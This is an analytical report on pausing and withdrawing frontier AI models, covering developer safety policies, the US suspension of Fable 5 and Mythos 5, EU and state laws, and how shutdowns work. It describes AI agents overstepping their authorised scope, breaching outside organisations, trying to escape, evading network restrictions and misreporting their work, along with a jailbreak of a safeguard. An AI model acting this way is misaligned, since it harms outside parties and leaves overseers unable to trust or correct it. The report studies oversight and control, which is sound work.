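Most written commitments on pausing depend on what a model can do and include little about what it is inclined to do. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes an approach he helped develop in 2023. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment or development if those safeguards are not ready.

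In his main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy a model with this ability only where determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the weights. Until the developer can meet both conditions, it should neither deploy nor keep the model. Because tests are imprecise, the developer can leave a margin for error by acting when a model comes close to the tripwire.

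Karnofsky presents this as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive. If the doubters are right, the commitment requires little more than running the tests. The approach was widespread by then. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three company policies, all of which set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fall short.

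In the decision rule, a capability test mainly helps estimate H, because it indicates how much harm a model could do, while evidence of misalignment mainly helps estimate q. A commitment based only on capability therefore doesn't specify what a developer should do about a model that disobeys its users but stays below every tripwire.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies act as if they had written commitments about misalignment years ago. A trigger written in 2020 might have been that an AI "exhibits what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior". The essay argues that models have since done this, or nearly done it, so companies should pause development. However, a single odd act could satisfy the phrase "looks like", and a developer could fairly reply that people in 2020 would have set the trigger too low. But a company can say the same about any trigger once a model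 has reached it, which is a good reason to specify in advance how strong the evidence must be.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, ties increasingly strict safeguards to AI safety levels (ASLs). According to Karnofsky, the early version committed the company to pause deployment and development whenever necessary to keep to those safeguards. Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had not fully kept that promise when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic replied that it had defined the ASL-4 capability thresholds, but it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests that the 2023 text also required.

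*All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the 2025 policy as requiring an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The developer therefore has to show that q is low before going ahead, instead of waiting for evidence that it is high.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

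The decision rule partly supports this condition. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a pause by Anthropic averts less of the harm. If e, the share of harm averted, fell from 1 to 0.2, the threshold would rise from 1% to 5%, but there would still be a threshold. The condition also suits dangerous capabilities better than misalignment. A criminal who cannot use Anthropic's model may be able to use a rival's. But if the danger is a fault in Anthropic's own model, suspending that model prevents the harm it would have done, however close the rival is.

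In August 2026, after its models had breached three organisations, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. In November, however, it delayed training as a precaution. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the delay was at least six weeks, which Amodei considered substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic thus accepted a delay even though any lead it had was probably short. In an essay quoted by KTVU, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This promise does not specify what evidence would lead the company to that belief.

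#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also began with capabilities. In the version that Karnofsky describes, the company could deploy only models that it rated "medium" or below after adding safeguards, and could continue developing only those it rated "high" or below. When OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet new laws, it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework covers models used internally only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

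By August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the decision to Astra nearing the critical threshold for hacking. Most of the existing text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

OpenAI has dealt with misalignment mainly in other documents. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such behaviour, but does not commit it to stopping. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, goes further by requiring a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. The company judges whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. As with Anthropic's affirmative case,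 OpenAI holds the model back until the evidence is good enough. But this judgement leaves more room for commercial pressure than a fixed trigger would.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework explicitly allowed for a pause but did not require one. If a model reached a capability threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would either put further deployment or development on hold or add other protocols, such as more precise warning tests. In the 2025 versions, the company also approached misalignment through capability, by assessing whether a model reasons well enough about its situation to get around basic oversight. A model could have that ability and never use it, so this too is mostly a test of H.

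*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends vague early commitments as first versions that companies can improve with experience. It suggests that critics focus more on how often companies revise their commitments and whether those companies resolve open questions. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reveals a problem with this standard, since a company can also use a revision to drop a promise that has become inconvenient.

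### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026 (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*), but announced on 28 September that it would not. The model was in some ways better than GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* mentions better writing, more success with complex tasks done unaided, and less "laziness", a tendency to try less hard when a task gets difficult.

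But internal tests found that it had become less honest with users about what it had and had not done, according to the Wall Street Journal passages that thezvi quotes. It had also become more likely to exceed its authorised scope, pushing ahead without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. These faults make each other worse, because a user can correct the damage if an agent accurately reports that it overstepped, but a false report delays discovery.

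Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reproduces a statement in which Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task meets resistance. OpenAI held the model back even though this trade-off is the innocent explanation for a repeated pattern.

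OpenAI could recognise the pattern partly because it had something to compare the model with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of deception in coding, honesty when a search tool is broken, and respect for warnings. OpenAI did not announce that it had found hidden intent, and it was still looking for the cause when it made the decision.

Acting on this evidence was easier because withholding an upgrade costs less than withdrawing the whole product. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised the revenue of a product earning $26 billion a year by 5%, each week of delay cost $25 million. Withdrawing the product would have cost $500 million a week, so the threshold for q would have been 20 times higher.

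Rai reports that Jain said the company's bar is particularly high when it releases models to users. OpenAI later explained that it relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research, and that the model's own alignment matters more as access widens. This is consistent with the decision rule, because millions of users multiply both the number of misaligned acts and the harm they can do. However, internal models often have wider permissions, so a lower bar inside the company is justified only if containment works, and it failed in July. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that Jain insisted OpenAI was also committed to safety in its own testing.

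Altman said on CNBC, according to thezvi, that the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. This reading has good support. An assistant that misreports its work is a poor product, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. It also did not abandon the 6.1 generation. OpenAI published a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and now lists GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models. The announcement also came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and a meeting between AI executives and President Trump, when a display of caution was useful.

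OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a model that was better at much of what customers pay for, and in November it cited the decision as an example of slowing down to meet its safety standards. Withholding the model served both safety and OpenAI's commercial interest, so both could explain the decision. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will withhold an upgrade because of a repeated pattern, but weak evidence that it would withdraw a profitable product over a fault that customers could not see.

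### Would catching a model in the act be enough?

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, doubted that even much stronger evidence would persuade a developer to pause. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), he imagined a company whose AI systems do most of its research. Its monitoring catches one of them trying to escape, and some staff want to shut the model down. Their opponents can answer that this was one strange incident, that the model may have been imitating fiction, and that competitors are close behind. Shlegeris thought the company might well keep using the model. He concluded that developers should prepare to work safely with models they already know to be untrustworthy.

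Events in 2026 contradict the strongest version of this argument. In the 20 September incident, the escaped model had only sent queries to a public chatbot, and OpenAI's own monitoring had caught it, yet the company then paused a much larger part of its work. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had already called the company's August pause a positive sign.

Other events support Shlegeris. Despite the warnings of May and June, OpenAI's staff let the hacking tests continue. The pauses came only after agents had attacked an outside company and the attack had become widely known, whereas Shlegeris was writing about an attempt that does no visible damage. Companies also gave the kind of innocent explanation he expected, blaming misconfigured tests and accidental internet access. The pauses mostly affected training runs and unreleased models. Axios observed in August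 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and both continued to sell their existing models.

His scenario also has higher stakes than anything in 2026, because a pause would nearly halt a company whose AI systems do most of its research. If a two-week pause then cost $20 billion instead of $1 billion, the threshold would rise from 1% to 20%, and a pattern with stated intent, at 9%, would no longer be enough to justify a pause. H would probably rise too, since such systems could do more damage. But most of that damage would fall on other people, while the company would bear the cost of the pause.

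## Who can order a pause

One way to overcome a developer's reluctance to pause is to let a public authority order it. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their launch. Officials were worried about misuse, not misalignment, but the episode is the best evidence so far of how quickly a forced pause can happen and what can go wrong.

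### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

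On the Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that his researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei then argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, later said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that he had refused.

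On Friday at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, notes that he gave no reason and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to do this. Both models were off worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

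### The dispute over the evidence

Nobody disputed that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard, but Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about how much this would help an attacker. In a post quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

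Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all the other models Anthropic tested (at least eight) could do this too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also had some outside support. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

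The government had a better argument than these tests suggest. An official told Axios that Mythos was more capable than anything else on the market, so a bypass that yielded little in Amazon's tests might yield more for someone else. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. But it was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

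*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two standards behind the factual dispute. Under an incremental-risk standard, a government restricts a model only if the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability-based standard, a sensitive capability is enough to justify a restriction, whatever other models can do. In the decision rule above, the incremental standard concerns e, the share of the harm that a pause would prevent. If attackers can get the same help from eight other models, withdrawing one prevents almost none of the harm. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the capability-based standard, because no one can take back a capability once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late.

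A regulator acting on misalignment would mostly avoid this dispute, because the harm comes from the model itself.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered the legal basis plausible but unsettled.

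Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two main objections to the letter. First, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreign nationals of every country and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The second objection is more fundamental. Export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, but a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

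The government could reply that a model's answers alone can transfer its abilities, because a rival can train its own model on large numbers of them. Rozenshtein suggests that the government could also argue that some answers, such as information needed to carry out a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. He points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

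Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued the government on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026), but the suit ended once access had returned. The Commerce Department therefore still has a power that it has used once and that no court has confirmed or rejected.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 began returning to users the next day.

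In return, Anthropic committed to detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion in its suit, notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

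The suspension affected customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* of interruptions for companies whose software automatically adopted the newest one. Customers had had only three days to build on Fable 5, and the disruption would probably have been much worse after a year.

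The model was also more restricted when it returned. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes user complaints that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions.

### Fast action and unproven judgement

The worldwide shutdown came less than two days after the government received a warning, and Anthropic carried out the order in under seven hours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began copying its source code about 44 hours after their first breach. A public authority can therefore act about as fast as a real attack unfolds, if someone warns it immediately and the developer obeys.

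In the June case, the government relied on Amazon for detection. Its order restricted who could use the models, so American staff could legally have kept running them inside the company. The same kind of order would therefore not necessarily stop a misaligned agent. If Commerce had sent such a letter to OpenAI during the July attack, the company could have complied by removing foreign staff from the test and leaving the agents running.

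It is much harder to establish whether the government judged the danger correctly. Anthropic said in June that no one had shown it a concerning jailbreak that had led to harm. The government may have overreacted, or its order may have come in time to prevent harm. The settlement doesn't show which, because Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to accept a new classifier even if it thought the old one was adequate.

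### The European power to withdraw a model

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. It can obtain access through a model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

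The Commission set out this access in more detail in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. It can extend to the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what its evaluators are doing. As written, this goes further than what OpenAI has given its outside assessors.

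Under *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This is worded as a request, but under *Article 101* a developer who refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $26 billion, the maximum is $780 million. If a fifth of that revenue came from the EU, withdrawing from the EU market would cost $100 million a week in lost sales. The maximum fine would exceed the lost sales from a withdrawal of less than about eight weeks, but a company expecting a longer one might find it cheaper to refuse.

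The Act sets no fixed deadline for any of this. The Commission chooses a time limit for each request and can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

Interim measures require a risk of serious damage and a finding that, on first examination, the developer has broken the Act. The second condition might not be met in a case of misalignment, because a developer may comply with the Act and still find that its model misbehaves. The Commission could make a request under Article 93 without finding an infringement, but it would have to wait for the developer to comply.

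These powers also may not cover a model that only its developer uses. Making a model available on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives arguments for coverage, including that the Act applies to providers who put a system into service and to systems whose output is used in the EU. It also gives arguments against, which rely on the Act's exemptions for scientific research and for testing before release. Those exemptions fit poorly when a company uses an unreleased model to write its commercial software, because that is more than research. They fit the hacking test behind the July attack much better, although a regulator would most have needed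 the power to stop a model in that case.

### Reporting laws and their deadlines

American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025).

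SB 53 covers more of developers' internal use of models than the European definitions do, since large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes these summaries as quarterly. But SB 53 does not let the state suspend a model. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft called the draft's shutdown provision "a disclosure requirement only", and contrasted it with SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down.

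New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on disclosure, with a deadline of 72 hours for safety incidents.

At the federal level, an executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government access to advanced models before release but explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law. OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, after a government request. Voluntary arrangements may therefore constrain developers more than their wording suggests, because developers know what Commerce can do if they refuse.

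| Law | Power to stop a model | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes, by requiring a licence for foreign users; legally untested for remote access | Immediate |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by a request backed by fines, or by interim measures | Set case by case |
| California's SB 53 | None; reporting only | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | None; reporting only | 72 hours, from 2027 |

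An agent can do a lot before these deadlines pass. Even if OpenAI had discovered the attack on Hugging Face the moment it began, a report filed 72 hours later would have come too late to stop any of it, because the intrusion lasted only about two and a half days. California's 24-hour deadline would not have applied, because stolen code does not threaten anyone's life, and the 15-day deadline would have been far too long. Even within 24 hours, the faster self-spreading program in the earlier example would grow 16-fold.

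California's reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that discovered an incident as late as OpenAI did in the Medicare case could report it to the state 59 to 89 days after it happened and still meet the deadline.

Reports are more useful if they cover early warning signs as well as attacks. OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May. If the law had treated this as a critical safety incident, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and a regulator with the power to order a stop would have had time to investigate. What developers must report may therefore matter more than whether they have three days or fifteen to report it.

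### Developer, regulator, court or cloud provider

| | Speed | Information | Incentive | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hours after an alert | Full logs, model internals and staff | Pays for the pause; others suffer most of the harm | To its board and customers |
| Regulator | A day or two after a warning | Depends on disclosures, tips and powers of access | Loses no sales, but may face political pressure | To the legislature and courts, usually afterwards |
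| Court | Weeks or months | What the parties present | Little stake in the outcome | Public reasons and appeals |
| Cloud provider | Potentially hours | Computing use, but often not what the model is doing | Earns money from the developer and may own part of it | Mainly through contracts |

Only the developer can routinely act within hours, as OpenAI did in September, because its staff have the logs and the controls. But Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that while firms may have technical expertise that governments lack, they may also have strong commercial incentives that do not necessarily match the public interest.

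A regulator loses no revenue when it orders a pause, so it should be more willing than a developer to order one. It may be too willing, since the public is likely to blame officials for a disaster they failed to prevent, while the harm from a needless pause is spread over many users. It can also be too reluctant. Rozenshtein expected the US government to want a quick settlement with Anthropic because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Hoefer doubts that agencies have the technical capacity to judge how much a new model adds to existing dangers. He suggests that lacking this capacity pushes them towards the capability-based standard, which is easier to apply and would restrict many more models.

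Courts are too slow to order an urgent pause. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, the government began to blacklist the company as a risk to the military's supply chain on 27 February. A judge blocked one of the orders four weeks later, on 26 March, and gave a full ruling on 27 August. Judges are better placed to review a pause that someone else has ordered, because they hear both sides and publish their reasons. But even a review can come too late. Legion sued 11 days into the suspension of Fable 5, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

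The companies that host AI models could in principle cut off computing power within hours, but they have mixed motives. Amazon, for example, reported the jailbreak but was also a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. A single host may also be unable to stop a model alone, since customers could reach Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic itself. The host matters most if an agent escapes to rented servers, as Aguirre fears, because the company that owns the servers may then be the only one able to switch the agent off.

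The developer should have the first duty to stop a model, because any other party needs time to learn what has happened. A regulator needs the power to act when the developer refuses or fails to notice the problem, and the case for that power is strongest where the harm would fall on outsiders. Cloud providers need instructions agreed in advance so that they don't have to decide alone whether to cut off a customer.

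### The risk of political abuse

A government that can switch off a company's main product can use this power to punish the company for unrelated reasons. Anthropic had already been through something similar when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" because of concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

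Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the label was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that invoking national security is "not a blank check". In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim".

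This ruling did not concern the export order. In that case, Amazon had demonstrated a real bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, and Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Suspicion of a connection does damage even if unfounded. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A regulator without its own access to the models depends on that openness.

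Anthropic did not object to the power itself. It had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Amodei published an essay proposing that such decisions be based on third-party assessment and that the law guard against political favouritism. Hoefer wants a published standard that specifies which test results lead to which restrictions. In a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had judged all models by the same standard and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what he would require before restoring access and who would decide.

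Some of these safeguards take time that an urgent case may not allow. The 21 days that the EU gives a developer to answer preliminary findings would have outlasted the entire Anthropic suspension. Developers also can't rely on courts for a quick remedy. In April a federal appeals court refused to suspend the supply-chain label while Anthropic's case continued. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to the financial harm to one company.

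The law could combine speed with fairness by letting a regulator order a pause immediately but making the order expire unless an independent reviewer confirms it within a set time. With a limit of seven days, the Commerce Department would have had to present its evidence on Fable 5 by 19 June, 11 days before it lifted the controls. The reviewer could see secret evidence under terms similar to the EU's, which already allow named outside lawyers and technical experts to read unredacted documents under strict confidentiality.

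## How a pause is carried out and ended

The developer's engineers have to carry out a pause, whoever orders it. Instead of switching the model off, they can sometimes restrict who uses it, how often, with which features and for what purposes.

### From limits to full shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues group these measures into five kinds, which a developer can combine. Both of their worked examples involve people misusing a model, and some of the measures are less useful when the fault is in the model itself.

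| Measure | Examples | Effect on a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking some users; admitting only approved ones | Fewer sessions, with the same fault in each |
| Limits on frequency | Caps on prompts, tool calls, users or applications | Harm builds up more slowly |
| Limits on features | Output filters, regular session resets, less autonomy | Some misaligned acts become impossible or less likely |
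| Limits on uses | No high-stakes work; no web browsing or other tools | Each misaligned act does less damage |
| Shutdown | Withdrawal from the market; cutting the power; destroying the model | No further acts by copies the developer controls |

Blocking individual users does little about misalignment. Limiting access to a list of approved users is more useful, because it reduces traffic and keeps the model available to customers who have no substitute. However, those customers are still using a faulty model.

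Capping how often the model is used reduces harm while the developer responds. In the earlier example of public use, the model commits 20 misaligned acts on average up to the monitor's first flag, and 50 more during a five-day response. If the developer cut traffic to a tenth as soon as the flag appeared, 5 more would follow instead of 50, for a total of 25 instead of 70. The developer could lift the cap quickly if the alarm proved false. But a cap offers little protection when a single act can do irreversible harm.

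Limits on features and tools work best when they match the fault. An agent that bypasses network restrictions can do much less damage without web access, and regular resets would prevent the very long runs in which OpenAI's model lost its instructions. A badly chosen limit could make the fault worse. For example, reducing the amount of text a model can process at once, which is also on the list, might cause it to lose its instructions even sooner.

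Shutdowns also vary in how complete they are. A developer that withdraws a model from the market can still study and repair it, but the developer's own staff may keep using it. Cutting the power to the servers stops every session on them. Destroying the model is the most thorough option, but it also destroys evidence about what caused the fault. O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing earlier versions as well if it is unclear whether they share the fault.

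### Preparing for a stop

How quickly a developer can do any of this depends on how well it has prepared. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a written response plan that specifies which findings lead to which measures, who decides, and who takes over if that person is unavailable. They also recommend that staff train with the plan in advance.

Some measures should take effect automatically. Once a model has sent its weights to an outside server, no later decision can bring them back, so the system has to block the transfer before anyone has time to meet. Nuclear reactors similarly shut down automatically when sensors detect abnormal readings. But automatic triggers cover only the dangers that someone foresaw, so people also need the authority to act when no trigger has fired.

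Developers can also give many employees the authority to call a pause. O'Brien and colleagues offer Toyota as one possible model, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. A similar rule might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board more than six weeks before the attack began. The rule would also cause more needless stops. A needless stop does little harm in a hacking test but a great deal in a product that millions of people use, so a developer might let any employee stop a test but only a few people withdraw a product.

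### What a stop does not reach

Shutting down a model has no effect on copies outside the developer's control, or on anything the model has already done.

An order to pause has to explicitly cover the developer's internal use of the model, including tests, training runs and any work that one AI agent hands to another. OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face mainly to a research model that was never available outside the company, so closing every customer's account would not have stopped it. The order also has to cover partner companies that hold the weights or run the model on their machines. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on procedures with these companies in advance.

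The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and ask hosting companies to stop offering the faulty one. A stolen copy is even harder to deal with because the thief has a reason to hide it and the copy runs without the developer's monitors.

Agents may also have left software, new accounts or stolen passwords on other people's systems. Stopping an agent prevents it from adding more, but the owners of those systems usually have to remove what is already there, which they can't do until they know about it. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In the three months since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had also paused and resumed training twice.

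The results of a misaligned act can also spread through other AI models. After OpenAI closed its long-running model's unauthorised upload to GitHub, six later record-setting entries in the same benchmark cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, which had read the upload and built on its method. That method was harmless, but harmful ones can spread the same way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face learned from notes that others had left on a shared server. If engineers repair a model but leave such notes in place, the next sessions may continue where the old ones stopped.

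To stop a model thoroughly, engineers have to close access to it, end running sessions, revoke every password and key it could use, save the logs, clear shared storage and trace which outside systems its agents reached.

### Customers and fallback models

Developers have withdrawn public models quickly. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it produced made-up information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few customers depended on either model by then. They expect withdrawals to become harder as more people use a model and apply it to more sensitive work. A sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths in some industries.

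They therefore want developers and customers to agree in their contracts on a fallback, such as an earlier model, conventional software or human staff. An earlier model is usually the most convenient, but it may share the fault if the developer trained it in a similar way. Switching to another company's model doesn't necessarily avoid this problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both found agents that exceed their permissions to finish a task.

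A fallback also has to be ready. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, although it had replaced that version only days earlier. Restoring a model that left service months ago could take longer, and customers' software may no longer work well with it. A customer could check this in advance by sending a small share of its work to the fallback every day.

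For some decisions, relying on a fallback may be worse than never using the model. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

The voluntary pauses of 2026 provide little evidence about how much customers depend on a model, because none of the four described below withdrew a model that the public was using.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI paused only the deployment of its long-running model. Staff lost access to it, but its developers kept training it as part of the repair. OpenAI suspended the model after it repeatedly worked around restrictions, which existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI did not publish the dates of the pause, but in its account of 20 July it wrote that redeployment had begun several weeks earlier.

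The company turned the failures into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made its behaviour safer in real use. It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which kept it aligned for longer. It also built the monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI replayed past failures both to check the new monitor and to test whether the pause could end. The model still committed misaligned acts in the replay, so the restart depended on the safeguards catching them.

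OpenAI rated the acts that the safeguards missed as low severity, but this is debatable. In one case, the model tried without a good reason to connect to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end, which did no damage only because the command timed out. If failed attempts also count as evidence about a model, these acts resemble the overreach that led to the pause.

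OpenAI restored only limited access and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the weeks that followed. If, for example, staff ran 2,000 sessions a day for three weeks, or 42,000 in all, finding no incidents would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 14,000 sessions. If the monitor missed half of all misaligned acts, the limit would be about 1 in 7,000.

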